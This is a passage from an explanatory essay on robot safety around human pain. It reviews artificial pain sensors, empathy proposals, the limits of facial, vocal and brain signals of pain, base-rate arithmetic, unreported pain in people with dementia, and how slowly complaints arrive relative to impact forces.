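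Salge and Polani expect empowerment to guide a robot alongside its main task, and they do not offer it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. On that reading, the pinch shows that a designer needs a separate measure for pain as well as empowerment.

### From tiles to bodies

The calculation grows quickly with the number of steps. On the tiled floor, there are 25 possible sequences of two moves and almost 10 million of ten. If a human arm had seven joints and each could move forward, move back or stay still, there would be 2,187 possible actions per step and nearly 4.8 million two-step sequences. The calculation for a real person would be larger still, because joints move continuously and the rest of the body moves too.

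Salge and Polani list several ways to compute empowerment faster. A program can keep only the action sequences that lead to clearly different results, or test a random sample of sequences, though sampling works well only when the results of actions are certain and do not spread out too much. For continuous movement, it can approximate the link between action and result with a simple equation that includes random noise. Neural networks can estimate empowerment faster still, and one version, published by Mohamed and Jimenez Rezende in 2015, needs no explicit model of the world. Because of these results, Salge and Polani expected the method to scale to real robots, but the essay calls scaling it up a very difficult challenge.

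Modeling the person may be a bigger problem than speed. To calculate someone's empowerment, the robot needs a model of what she can do and perceive. In the simulations with a laser, the person was a point that perceived only its own position. A robot using that model would protect her mobility but not her sight or her hands. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of senses determines which abilities the robot protects, so the designer has to list abilities instead of injuries.

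The robot also still needs a list of injuries to make its predictions. It can't tell that crushing a wrist will reduce what a person can do unless it can predict that the wrist will break and that a broken wrist can't grip. The empowerment formula doesn't replace the impact tests that supply this knowledge, but it adds a common scale for comparing a broken wrist with a blocked exit. As in the comparative account, someone also has to choose the state from which to measure the loss.

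### A robot with reflexes

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, aimed mainly to stop robots from damaging themselves. They suggested only that better reflexes "may improve human safety" in a collision. Despite the title, they say they deal with nociceptive signals, not pain as an emotional experience.

They designed an imaginary skin 20 millimetres thick, with three layers that hold simulated nerve cells. Each cell either fires or doesn't, and then rests briefly before it can fire again. The deeper an object sinks in, the more cells it sets off. In the top layer, the number of active cells at a depth *δ* is

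*r*(*δ*) = *ρ* · π*δ* (2*r*_c*δ* − *δ*²)

where *ρ* is the number of cells per cubic metre and *r*_c is the radius of the object. With their figures of 10 million cells per cubic metre and a radius of 10 centimetres, a dent of 1 millimetre sets off about 6 cells and a dent of 2 millimetres about 25. Other signals represent how fast the object sinks in, the stress on the skin and how often the contact repeats.

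The controller sorts the signals into four classes. In the "no pain" class, the arm holds its position against the push. "Light pain" makes it retreat smoothly and return when the contact ends, and "moderate pain" makes it retreat faster and further. In "severe pain", the arm abandons its task. Its motors then only support its weight and damp its movement, and it needs a person's help to resume.

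For the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin fitted a KUKA lightweight arm with a commercial fingertip sensor. They had not built the skin, so they used the sensor's pressure readings in place of the simulated cells. When someone pressed the fingertip with a finger, the arm responded according to the class of pain. After they added temperature as an input, the arm also backed away from a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, turning every joint by 5 degrees and waiting four seconds before it returned. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* describes the work as a first step towards a reflex controller, and treats keeping robots from hurting people as a higher priority than keeping them from hurting themselves.

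The test shows that a robot can respond to contact with graded withdrawal, but it did not measure whether the person was safer. If someone's finger is between the robot's fingertip and a table, a quick retreat would help only if the arm moves away from the table.

### From artificial pain to empathy

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind*, went much further. He noted that Kuehn and Haddadin had not considered empathy, and proposed that robots could develop it in stages:

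1. Designers build a nervous system for pain into the robot.
2. The robot develops the equivalent of a mirror neuron system, which in people is thought to respond both to their own actions and to the same actions in others. Through it, the robot comes to feel pain that it sees in someone else.
3. It remembers what relieved its own pain in a similar situation, and does the same for the other person.
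4. A simple form of morality emerges.

Asada suggests that such a robot might solve the problem of Asimov's First Law, and that it might have a right to moral treatment in return.

His group had built a soft touch sensor, in which a magnetic disc sits in silicone rubber above four flat coils. When something pushes the disc, the electrical properties of the coils change, and the force in three directions can be measured from this change. The sensor could distinguish a hammer blow from a rubbing finger because the blow produced a sharper signal. For the second stage, Asada cites a computer model by Nagai and colleagues in which a robot at first sees too poorly to tell its own movements from other people's. Its vision improves, but the early links remain, so watching a movement still activates the commands for making it. The model dealt with movement, not pain. The stage in which the robot shares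 someone's pain exists as a block diagram, and Asada calls the moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now.

Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence that the robot would feel pain or become aware of other people's suffering. In a brain study that Asada relies on, Singer and colleagues found that people who saw a loved one in pain showed activity in the parts of the pain network that make pain unpleasant, but not in the parts that register where and how strong it is. The robot's touch sensor supplies information about location and strength. If the finding carries over to machines at all, nobody has built the component that empathy needs, which is the one that makes pain unpleasant.

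Living things regulate their bodies to stay within a range compatible with life. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, treat feelings as expressions of how well that regulation is going. They proposed that a machine with a soft, vulnerable body that had to regulate itself in a similar way might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and might care about what it does.

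The experiment that followed, reported in *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), trained a small neural network with no body to recognise handwritten digits. The digits it accepted changed its learning rate, which is the size of the corrections it makes after errors. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and accepting one from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network tested copies of itself on recent images to decide whether to accept the current digit. Misreading a digit could therefore damage its ability to learn.

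Man and colleagues then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. With no swaps, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. A stake in its own functioning can therefore help a program adapt, at least on two simple sets of images. The experiment does not show whether such a program would protect anyone else.

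Man and colleagues recognize the risk in machines that look after themselves. They repeat a 2019 suggestion to give the machines more feelings so that the machines can understand the self-interest of others. Their experiment did not test this suggestion.

### From the robot's damage to a person's

Some of the information in a robot's damage signals also applies to people. When a robot's bare fingertip presses on someone's arm, the force on the arm equals the force on the fingertip and lasts as long. If the robot also knows the contact area, it can estimate the pressure. A surface that is too hot for the sensor may well be too hot for a hand. A designer could set the robot's threshold for "light pain" at the pressure where people first feel pain. This would give the robot a useful reflex, but the threshold would come from volunteers' reports, and calling the signal "pain" would add no information.

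Once the robot holds a tool, the pressure on its skin no longer matches the pressure on the person. If it pushes a screwdriver against someone with a force of 20 newtons, the pressure on 10 square centimetres of its palm is 2 newtons per square centimetre, which its skin registers as a gentle touch. At the tip, over a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, enough to draw blood and four times the limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for sustained pressure on the breastbone.

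Robots and people are also made of different materials. Kuehn and Haddadin gave their imaginary skin the stiffness of a soft polystyrene, which is far stiffer than muscle or fat. A robot may survive a blade that would cut open a person's hand, but water that does people no harm may ruin its electronics. It has no equivalent of an allergy, a pressure sore or poisoning by medication. A violinist may fear losing the use of her hands, whereas a technician can replace a robot's gripper in an afternoon.

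Even if a robot's pain perfectly matched a person's, the robot could recognise that person's pain without wanting to prevent it, as a torturer does. The designer would still have to make the person's pain count against an action, and could do the same for a robot that feels no pain. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) takes this more direct approach. It formalises Asimov's First Law as an "empathetic" agent whose only preference is to prevent another agent from coming to harm, though it does not present Asimov's laws as a practical solution.

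A defender of artificial pain could answer that a robot learns more from experience than from a rule. A robot that has hit its own padded arm with a hundred household objects has learned something about the harm hammers and corners can do, without hurting a volunteer. That is a good reason to build sensitive skins and let robots practise on them, provided that someone checks what a robot has learned against human tissue before the robot applies it to a person.

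## Can sensors tell pain from effort, fear or pleasure?

A grimace, a scream and a racing pulse can all be signs of pain, but a person enjoying a roller coaster may show all three. The pain recognisers described earlier mostly learned to tell pain from rest, or strong pain from weak. People near robots are often lifting boxes, laughing, arguing or jumping at noises, so a designer needs to know whether the signs of pain differ from those of other intense states, and whether a sensor can detect the difference.

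### Faces in victory and defeat

*Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) is the best-known evidence against relying on faces. The study used photographs of people at emotional peaks, including professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), one group of 15 people saw only the faces, another 15 saw only the bodies, and another 15 saw both. Those who saw only faces did no better than chance at telling positive from negative emotions, while those who saw bodies, with or without faces, were far more accurate.

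The viewers were mostly unaware of this. Of those who saw face and body together, 53 percent said they had relied on the face. When the researchers pasted faces onto bodies from the opposite situation, such as a winner's face on a loser's body, viewers usually went by the body. In another experiment, which used faces from peak moments of pain, pleasure, victory, defeat, grief and joy, viewers were more likely to call a positive face negative than to call a negative face negative. Todorov compares an extreme expression to music distorted by a loudspeaker turned up too far.

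Nobody asked the players how they felt, which weakens the tennis results. *Compositionality in the language of emotion* criticises the assumption that winners express positive feelings and losers negative ones. A player who wins a point while losing the match may roar with anger, and viewers who call her face negative would be right. However, this objection does not explain why bodies were so much easier to judge than faces.

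The faces may also have differed in ways that viewers missed. For *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained coders scored four facial movements in 176 faces of tennis players, half of them winners. Winners smiled more often than losers (27 percent against 10) and opened their mouths wide more often (53 percent against 32). A simple statistical rule based on these two movements sorted 65 percent of the faces correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers tested the rule on the same faces they used to fit it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

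The team then asked 75 people to rate the faces from negative to positive. They told 25 of them, correctly, that the more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners, told another 25 the opposite, and gave the rest no hint. None of the three groups could tell winners from losers, and the hints made almost no difference. Software could therefore find information in a face that people overlook, though these faces contained little of it.

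The coders also scored brow lowering and cheek raising, both of which add points to the facial pain score that many recognisers use. Winners lowered their brows in 45 percent of the photographs and losers in 36 percent. For cheek raising, the figures were 52 and 40 percent. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, but on these two movements a delighted athlete would score at least as high for pain as a dejected one.

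### The faces people expect and the faces people make

Observational studies have reported that faces in pain and at orgasm are very hard to tell apart. In *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures*, Chen, Crivelli and colleagues (2018) instead studied what people think these faces look like. Their 80 observers, half of them white Europeans and half Chinese, each watched 3,600 computer-animated faces that combined up to four randomly chosen facial movements. The observers labelled each animation "pain", "orgasm" or "other", and rated its intensity. The team then reconstructed each observer's mental image of the two expressions from the movements associated with each label.

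In both cultures, observers expected pain to pull the face inward, with a lowered brow, raised cheeks and a wrinkled nose. They expected orgasm to expand it, with raised brows. Europeans also expected a wide-open mouth, while Chinese observers expected a smile. A statistical classifier distinguished the images of pain from those of orgasm with average probabilities of 96 to 99 percent. Another 104 people, shown the reconstructed expressions on new faces, also told most of them apart easily.

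Chen and colleagues then compared these images with faces people actually made in 11 published studies of pain and three of orgasm. The expected faces of pain and orgasm had no characteristic movements in common, but the real ones shared brow lowering, cheek raising, upper lip raising, eye closure and an open mouth. Eyelid tightening, chin raising and blinking appeared in most of the pain studies but not in most of the orgasm studies.

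Both findings can therefore be true. A mental image is something like a caricature, keeping and perhaps exaggerating the movements that best identify an expression. It can also reflect how a culture thinks people ought to look. The durations differed too. Each animation lasted 2.25 seconds, while some studies of real faces recorded longer periods or a single moment.

On real faces, pain and orgasm share a movement from each of the four terms in the facial pain score, so a person in intense pleasure could in principle get the full 16 points. Training the software on faces that viewers agree look painful would not solve this, because it might learn a caricature of pain rather than how people in pain actually look. In the *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, viewers judged 63 percent of posed pain faces to be real, but only 56 to 57 percent of spontaneous ones.

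Facial expressions of pain also overlap with those of other unpleasant states. *EEVEE*, a study of animated faces, lists brow lowering and eyelid tightening as typical of pain, fear and anger, and nose wrinkling as typical of pain and disgust. In *Pain and Disgust*, Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013) used heat to cause pain in 60 people and pictures to cause disgust. They recorded nearly the same individual movements in both states, but the strengths and combinations differed. In pain, people mostly tightened the muscles around the eyes, either alone or together with those of the eyebrows. Software that weighs combinations of movements might use this difference, but a score that only adds up movements would lose most of it.

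*Automated Assessment of Pain* describes a 2006 study of newborns, who cannot report pain themselves. Software distinguished photographs taken during a heel prick from photographs of the newborns in four other states with 88 percent accuracy. The study shows that pain can look different from other states under controlled conditions. A robot watching an adult cook a meal would have a harder task, because it would not know in advance when pain might occur.

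### Screams

A microphone works even when the face is turned away. For *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls*, Frühholz, Dietziker and colleagues (2021) made 420 recordings of 12 people screaming as if in pain, fear, anger, joy, sadness or sensual pleasure, or shouting a neutral "ah". Software that used 88 acoustic features, such as pitch, assigned 79.8 percent of the recordings to the right one of the seven types, compared with the 14.3 percent expected from guessing.

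People found the task harder. The team played 84 of the screams to 33 listeners and a different 84 to another 29. Both groups had the most trouble telling screams of pain, fear and anger apart, and when they misjudged a scream they tended to choose one of these three. In a simpler test, 35 listeners chose between two types at a time, and they were slowest and least accurate when both types were among pain, fear and anger. *The emotional canvas of human screams* (Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules, 2021) reports a similar grouping in listeners' ratings of 30 screams from varied situations. Pain was grouped with anger and frustration, at the opposite end of a scale from surprise and happiness.

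Some of these confusions matter less than others to a robot's response. If it is leaning on a man's arm and he screams, it should ease off whether he is hurt, frightened or furious. Frühholz and colleagues similarly note that listeners may react suitably to an alarming scream even when they mistake its type. Confusing alarming screams with screams of joy or pleasure would cause trouble, but the 35 listeners were better at telling those apart. A robot that only has to separate alarming from harmless screams therefore has an easier task than one that has to identify pain.

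But the screams were acted, and acted screams may be easier to classify, just as posed faces are easier to recognise. Software trained on the screams also did no better than chance on quieter sounds such as laughs, crying and growls. A care robot will hear far more groans and sharp breaths than screams. The seven types also didn't include grunts of effort, which are the sounds a physiotherapy robot most needs to tell from pain.

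### Genuine and posed pain

In *Automatic decoding of facial movements reveals deceptive pain expressions*, Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014) tested whether people and software could tell real pain from faked pain. They filmed people with an arm in ice water and people faking pain with an arm in warm water. The 170 observers who judged the clips were right 51.9 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. Another 35 observers reached 55 percent after training. Software that tracked facial movements over time reached 85 percent.

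The mouth was the most useful clue to whether pain was faked. According to the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), people faking pain opened their mouths too regularly and with too little variation. Several of the same researchers, Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, had earlier filmed 26 people for *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (2009). *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* reports that, in a test of that size, the software was 88 percent accurate and human judges were 49 percent accurate.

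These results are good evidence that the timing of an expression carries information that a single photograph loses. This may partly explain why people misjudged the tennis players' faces in photographs. But telling real pain from faked pain is a different problem from telling pain from effort or delight, because the fakers were deliberately imitating pain and a man lifting a sofa is not.

Letting a robot ignore pain that it classified as fake would also be risky. With a 15 percent error rate on genuine pain, it would dismiss about one real cry in seven. A person may also exaggerate a wince because the robot missed the first one and they want it to stop.

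### Pain in the brain

Brain imaging suggests that pain has a distinctive physical trace, at least in the laboratory. Sensors would need such a trace to tell pain from other states. Wager et al. (2013), in *An fMRI-based neurologic signature of physical pain*, scanned 114 people across four studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow through the brain. They trained software to find a pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain a person felt from heat.

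The pattern works as a weighted sum. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the signature gives each voxel *i* a weight *wᵢ* according to how its activity relates to pain. For a new scan with activity *xᵢ* in each voxel, the score is

*S* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

Activity in a voxel with a positive weight raises the score, and activity in one with a negative weight lowers it. Two experiences can therefore activate many of the same regions and still get different scores.

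In 90 to 100 percent of the people tested across the four studies, the score distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and looking at distressing pictures related to rejection. The score detects more than nociception. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, it followed the pain people reported more closely than the heat itself. A strong opiate painkiller also reduced it substantially.

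Later work suggests that the signature is less specific to a person's own pain than it seemed. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, found that the score also distinguishes pictures of other people's pain from pictures without pain. A bystander who sees someone else's accident might therefore register as being in pain. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* gives more support for the signature's specificity. It compared brain activity during pain on the body's surface and in the internal organs with the pain signature and with signatures for several other states. The activity matched the pain signature four times as strongly as the one for social rejection and twelve times as strongly as the one for negative emotion, although its average correlation with the pain signature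 was only 0.074.

The signature also responded differently to heat and to pressure in *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants*, and most strongly to intense heat. Robots mostly press on people, so a measure built on heat pain may not transfer well to robotics.

*Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* notes that the brain regions many researchers had called the "pain matrix" also respond to damaging stimuli in people who feel no pain. Activity in a single region is therefore weak evidence of pain, which is why the signature depends on the pattern across regions.

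No robot will carry an fMRI scanner, so this work has little direct use. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* suggests that even a single scanner study could not confirm whether a face recogniser detects real pain. When healthy volunteers were given painful heat in a scanner, the existing brain signatures could not predict their facial expressions. The researchers had to train a separate signature for the face, which hardly overlapped with the others. Facial expressions and pain signatures seem to reflect different parts of the response to pain, so a recogniser could be right about one and wrong about the other.

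### Why arousal has no sign

Skin conductance and heart rate mainly track arousal, which is how activated the body is. Pain, fear, exercise and sexual pleasure all increase arousal. Measuring arousal can help tell an intense state from a calm one, but it does not reliably show whether the intense state is good or bad.

Bayes' rule makes the reason precise. Let *s* be a sensor reading. The odds that the person is in pain rather than pleasure change as follows:

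odds after = odds before × P(*s* | pain) / P(*s* | pleasure)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the reading occurs in the two states. If the sensor responds only to arousal, and the pain and the pleasure are equally arousing, the reading is just as likely in both. The ratio is then 1, and the reading does not change the odds. A more accurate sensor would not help, because it would still measure only arousal.

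Some signals in faces, voices and brains also occur without pain. *Rough is salient* describes how roughness, a harsh, fluctuating quality of sound, helps screams seize a listener's attention. In the study by Frühholz and colleagues, roughness accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in how alarming listeners found the screams, but it was also characteristic of screams of pleasure. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* cites evidence that one brain region showed the same pattern for feeling pain, seeing pain, disgust and unfairness.

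The intensity of an expression can even be misleading. Among the tennis players, the more active faces were more often those of winners, so a robot that treated a strong expression as a sign of pain would have attributed pain to winners more often than to losers.

### When pain is rare

Suppose a pain recogniser has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it raises an alarm in 90 percent of painful moments, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning it stays silent in 90 percent of painless ones. That is better than the system by Hihn and colleagues, which had 86 percent accuracy on the strongest heat pain. Suppose also that a person working with the robot is in pain in 1 percent of moments. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 moments.

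| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No pain | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

There are 1,080 alarms and only 90 are true, or about 8 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of painful moments, the share of true alarms is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

An alarm from the recogniser raises the probability of pain from 1 percent to 8 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1 percent. But the specificity would have to be 99.1 percent, at the same sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be correct.

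Repeating a check a second later helps less than an independent check would, because a man straining at a heavy box still looks much the same. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. If the errors were independent, two alarms in a row would multiply the odds of pain by 81, and 45 percent of such double alarms would be true. Adding a different sensor has a similar limit. *AVPENet*, a 2026 system, estimates pain from the face and from non-speech sounds. That combination should work well when the two make different mistakes, but poorly when a hard lift produces both a grimace and a groan.

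A specificity of 90 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the painless moments. If researchers measured it on people sitting still, it may be much lower for people who are exerting themselves. Suppose a third of the painless moments involve effort, and effort sets off the alarm half the time. False alarms then rise from 990 to 2,310, and fewer than 4 percent of all alarms are true. The live test by Dai and colleagues was an extreme case, because their first classifier classified every moving face as being in pain.

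### What context adds

People rarely judge a face by itself. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes an experiment that put the same kind of disgusted face on different bodies. Viewers called 80 percent of the expressions negative when the body was that of a man holding soiled underwear, but none when it was that of a bodybuilder showing off his muscles. Posture alone can also convey pain. Walsh (2014), in *Pain communication through body posture*, had 16 actors express pain and other states with their bodies. Twenty observers picked out the clearest images and another 40 confirmed them, which produced a reliable set of 144. Real postures are probably less clear than the ones selected.

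A robot has some context that a person looking at a photograph lacks, including whether, where and how hard it is touching someone, and what task it is doing. In the tests by Han and colleagues, a force of 60 newtons was above the typical pain threshold for the jaw muscle but below that for the thigh. The task affects how likely pain is. If a physiotherapy robot is stretching a stiff shoulder near its limit, pain might be present in 30 percent of moments instead of 1 percent. The same alarm from the same recogniser would then be correct 79 percent of the time.

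Timing also helps. A wince just after the force rises is more likely to come from the contact than one that began before the robot arrived. The robot can also ease off slightly and check whether the expression relaxes. Pain from the contact should usually fade, while an expression unrelated to the contact would not depend on the force. This test is imperfect, because easing off also reduces the effort of someone pushing against the arm, and some pain lasts after the pressure stops.

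A person's next action can be more informative than their expression. Someone who has been hurt may guard the spot or move away, and someone who enjoyed a massage may lean back into it. But this evidence comes late, and people also pull away because they are ticklish or startled.

Context can mislead as well. The bodybuilder's muscles changed how viewers saw the face without changing the face. If a designer programs a massage robot to assume that massages are pleasant and that pain occurs in one moment in 10,000, even an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of pain to only about 1 percent. The robot would then carry on through most real pain because of the designer's assumption. It is safer to let context raise the estimated probability of pain freely, but to limit how far context can lower it while the robot is touching someone.

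### An experiment for robots

Most of these studies compared posed or photographed expressions, or used pain that no robot had caused. To settle the question for robots, an experiment would need to record the same people in pain, effort, fear and pleasure, using sensors a robot could carry. A robot arm could press on volunteers until they felt slight pain, resist while they pushed hard against it, startle them and massage them. Each recording should be labelled with the person's own pain rating at the time, because a label based on force or a facial score would assume that these measures indicate pain, which is part of what the experiment is testing.

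The researchers would then compare moments of pain with moments of effort, fear and pleasure at the same heart rate. For each pair, they could report the likelihood ratio of an alarm. A ratio near 1 between pain and effort would mean that the recogniser was detecting arousal. They should also test the recogniser on new people and on a state left out of its training, since a robot will encounter expressions that no designer recorded.

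Most importantly, the researchers should compare a version of the software that receives only the contact data (the force, the place on the body and the task) with one that also receives the person's face and voice. If the second version is no better, a designer can leave out the camera, whatever psychologists conclude about faces. If it is much better, particularly for people whose pain starts at unusually low forces, then the face and voice provide information that a table of limits can't.

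Pain would still be far more common in the laboratory part than in ordinary life, so a second part would have to count alarms over many hours of normal work, with people who laugh, sneeze and carry shopping. Physiotherapy patients could take part during treatment that already hurts. This would avoid causing pain only for the experiment and would include some of the people missing from the volunteer studies.

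## What complaints and other behaviour fail to show

Experiments on pain have to treat the volunteers' own ratings as the truth because nobody has a better measure. Doctors also have to rely on the patient's rating, which is a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable) or a point marked on a line between the two. Even research on pain sensors, such as *Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods for Physiological Signals for Heat-Based Pain Recognition*, accepts self-report as the current gold standard.

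Complaints are also useful to a robot for reasons other than accuracy. The robot doesn't need to measure how thick a woman's skin is or detect whether her shoulder is inflamed, because her "ouch" already reflects both. "Stop" is also an order as well as evidence. She may want the contact to end for a reason other than pain, and the robot should obey even if it estimates that she is almost certainly unhurt.

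Nurses have long defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is", a definition from McCaffrey and Pasero that *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* quotes. Since pain can occur without injury, a complaint is strong evidence of pain but weaker evidence of injury.

The nurses' definition does not help with people who say nothing. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* reports the philosopher Aydede's argument that a clinician does not need words and can probably manage with behaviour such as facial expressions. That may be true of a nurse caring for a baby, but a robot is much worse at reading faces, and some people cannot show pain at all.

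### Silence without safety

Newborns in intensive care undergo an average of 10 to 14 painful procedures a day, according to *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*. They can cry, but a sedated patient on a ventilator may not be able to. Someone with locked-in syndrome is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Carers can estimate such a patient's pain, but *Assessing Pain Research* points out that the patient may have no way to agree with the estimate or dispute it.

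The best figures on unreported pain come from people with dementia who have broken a hip. A broken hip is painful for anyone, so researchers can compare how much pain relief patients with and without dementia receive. *Drug-based pain management for people with dementia after hip or pelvic fractures* (Moschinski, Kuske and colleagues, 2017) found 13 studies of patients' records, and in eight of them people with dementia received less pain relief. In one study of 98 patients, those with advanced dementia got a third as much morphine as other patients. In another, of 184 patients, people with dementia got 53 percent as much opioid as those without it.

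Doctors may hold back opioids from frail patients for fear of side effects, so a smaller dose does not prove that staff overlooked the pain. But other evidence suggests that staff often overlook it. In surveys that Moschinski and colleagues reviewed, nurses named the difficulty of assessing pain as the main barrier to treating it. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia* cites a study in which nearly a quarter of hospital patients with dementia were neither asked about pain nor formally assessed for it. It also reports that people with cognitive impairment often waited twice as long as others for pain relief in emergency departments.

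Dementia does not seem to make the pain milder. *Management in severe dementia*, a set of Brazilian recommendations, states that no study has shown any effect of dementia on sensitivity to pain, only on the ability to report it. Moschinski and colleagues, however, cite evidence that sensitivity increases. Neither source suggests that patients are quiet because they feel less pain.

Findings are less consistent outside hospitals. *Factors Associated with the Variation in Drug Prescription of Analgesics*, a review of care homes, finds that dementia was associated with lower use of painkillers, but notes that earlier work linked it with higher use.

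In one study that followed hip-fracture patients from hospital to nursing home, doctors had prescribed 91.5 percent of the opioids "as needed", so a patient got a dose only if she asked or a nurse noticed that she was in pain. On their first day in the nursing home, over a third of the patients received no opioid and 18.3 percent received no painkiller at all. A robot that eases its grip only when someone complains follows the same rule as an "as needed" prescription.

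A fixed routine may work better than relying on complaints. *Management of preoperative pain in elderly patients* examined a ward that managed pain before hip surgery with a standard procedure. Patients with and without cognitive impairment received similar amounts of strong opioids (13.1 and 10.8 milligrams a day). Elsewhere, patients with cognitive impairment typically get 20 to 60 percent less than those without. With only 69 patients, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, it is a reason to have a care robot check a patient's skin and position at set times, whether or not she has said anything.

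Other people are silent because they feel nothing. A few are born without a sense of pain, and many more lose feeling through diabetes or a spinal injury, like the man whose foot the delivery robot crushed. Some people feel pain but hide it. A stoical patient may think it shameful to complain about a machine. A resident who depends on a robot to reach the toilet may keep quiet in case staff take it away, and one who is afraid of her carer may not want to attract attention.

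Some injuries are also noticed too late for a complaint to prevent them. If a kitchen robot leaves a faulty gas heater running in a closed room, carbon monoxide may cause no more than a headache and drowsiness before the person loses consciousness. A radiation burn can take days or weeks to appear. A pressure sore starts with hours of pressure that may never hurt, particularly if the patient has lost feeling in the area.

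### Complaints without injury

People can complain when a robot has not injured them. They say "ouch" when a cold gripper startles them, when they open an electricity bill, or out of habit when they bump into something soft. A toddler may scream because the robot has tidied away his toys, and a man may jokingly tell a robot that it is killing him. "Stop it" may be meant for the dog or come from the television.

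Behaviour other than speech is just as ambiguous. *The association between cognitive ability and opioid prescribing in vulnerable older adults* warns that the behavioural symptoms of dementia can mimic pain, and even nurses who know the patient well find the two hard to tell apart. A resident who pushes a robot's arm away while it washes her may be in pain, frightened, or unwilling to be washed by a machine.

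Speech recognition adds its own errors. The microphone picks up noise from the robot's nearby motors, and the person may have an accent or slurred speech that the software handles badly. Repeating the word does not help much if the software mishears it for the same reason each time. The software also has to tell "stop" from "don't stop", and a short cry gives it much less sound to work with than a sentence.

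For a robot that can pause safely, most of these mistakes waste little time. Suppose the members of a household say "stop" to one another 40 times a day and to the robot once. If the robot pauses for five seconds each time, 40 of its 41 pauses are unnecessary, but they take less than three and a half minutes in total, and the robot never has to work out who meant what. When a pause is itself dangerous, as it is halfway through lifting a patient, "stop" has to mean getting the patient to a safe position.

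Users will still find the pauses irritating, and a designer may be tempted to filter out complaints that seem unfounded. Human carers already do this, though inconsistently. People judging whether someone is really in pain give more weight to behaviour than to words, according to *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*. The Brazilian recommendations report that a quarter of care-institution residents who complained of pain every day had received no painkillers.

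A filter trained on medical records would learn these habits. If its designer used morphine dose as a measure of pain, the filter would learn from the study of 98 hip fractures that people with advanced dementia feel a third of the pain. Records of later prescriptions have the same fault. *The Association of Cognitive Status and Post-Operative Opioid Prescribing in Older Adults* reports that, in an American cohort, patients with dementia were less likely than others to receive opioid prescriptions or refills after surgery.

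### Too late for a blow

Even a truthful complaint that the robot hears correctly takes time. The table compares the stages of a complaint with the impacts that Han and colleagues measured on volunteers' arms and thighs. Except in the first row, the times are round figures for a healthy, alert adult. The last row also assumes fast software and good brakes.

| Event | Time after first contact |
|---|---|
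| The force of the blow peaks | 0.03 to 0.04 seconds |
| A reflex starts to pull the limb away | About 0.1 seconds |
| The person presses a button she is already holding | About 0.2 seconds |
| She starts to cry out | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| She finishes saying "stop" | 0.6 to 0.9 seconds |
| The software recognises the word and the arm halts | About 1 second |

The force of a blow peaks in roughly a tenth of the time it takes the person to start crying out. Better speech recognition cannot remove this delay, because most of it comes from the person. Some of the pain also comes later, because the slowest pain fibres carry signals at about a metre per second, so the dull ache from a struck hand takes around a second to reach the brain. A complaint can prevent a second blow or get help sooner, but it comes too late to reduce the force of the first.

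Clamping is different because the force keeps growing while the robot closes. If the robot moves at speed *v* against a springy contact of stiffness *k*, and the complaint takes time *t* to have an effect, the force rises in the meantime by

Δ*F* = *kvt*

The foam pad in the earlier example has a stiffness of 17,200 newtons per metre. At 1 millimetre per second, a one-second delay after the person first feels pain adds 17 newtons to the force. At 10 millimetres per second, the same delay adds 172 newtons, more than the whole clamping limit Behrens and colleagues propose for the upper arm.

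A designer can rearrange the formula to find the highest speed at which complaints are still useful. If the force may rise by at most 20 newtons after pain begins, a robot that relies on speech can close at up to 1.2 millimetres per second. If the person holds a button and the total delay is 0.3 seconds, it can close at up to 3.9 millimetres per second. Flesh is softer than this pad on a rigid arm, so the true limits are probably higher. Even so, such speeds suit a stretching or massage robot much better than a gripper that must pick up a box every few seconds.

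### Rewarding fewer complaints

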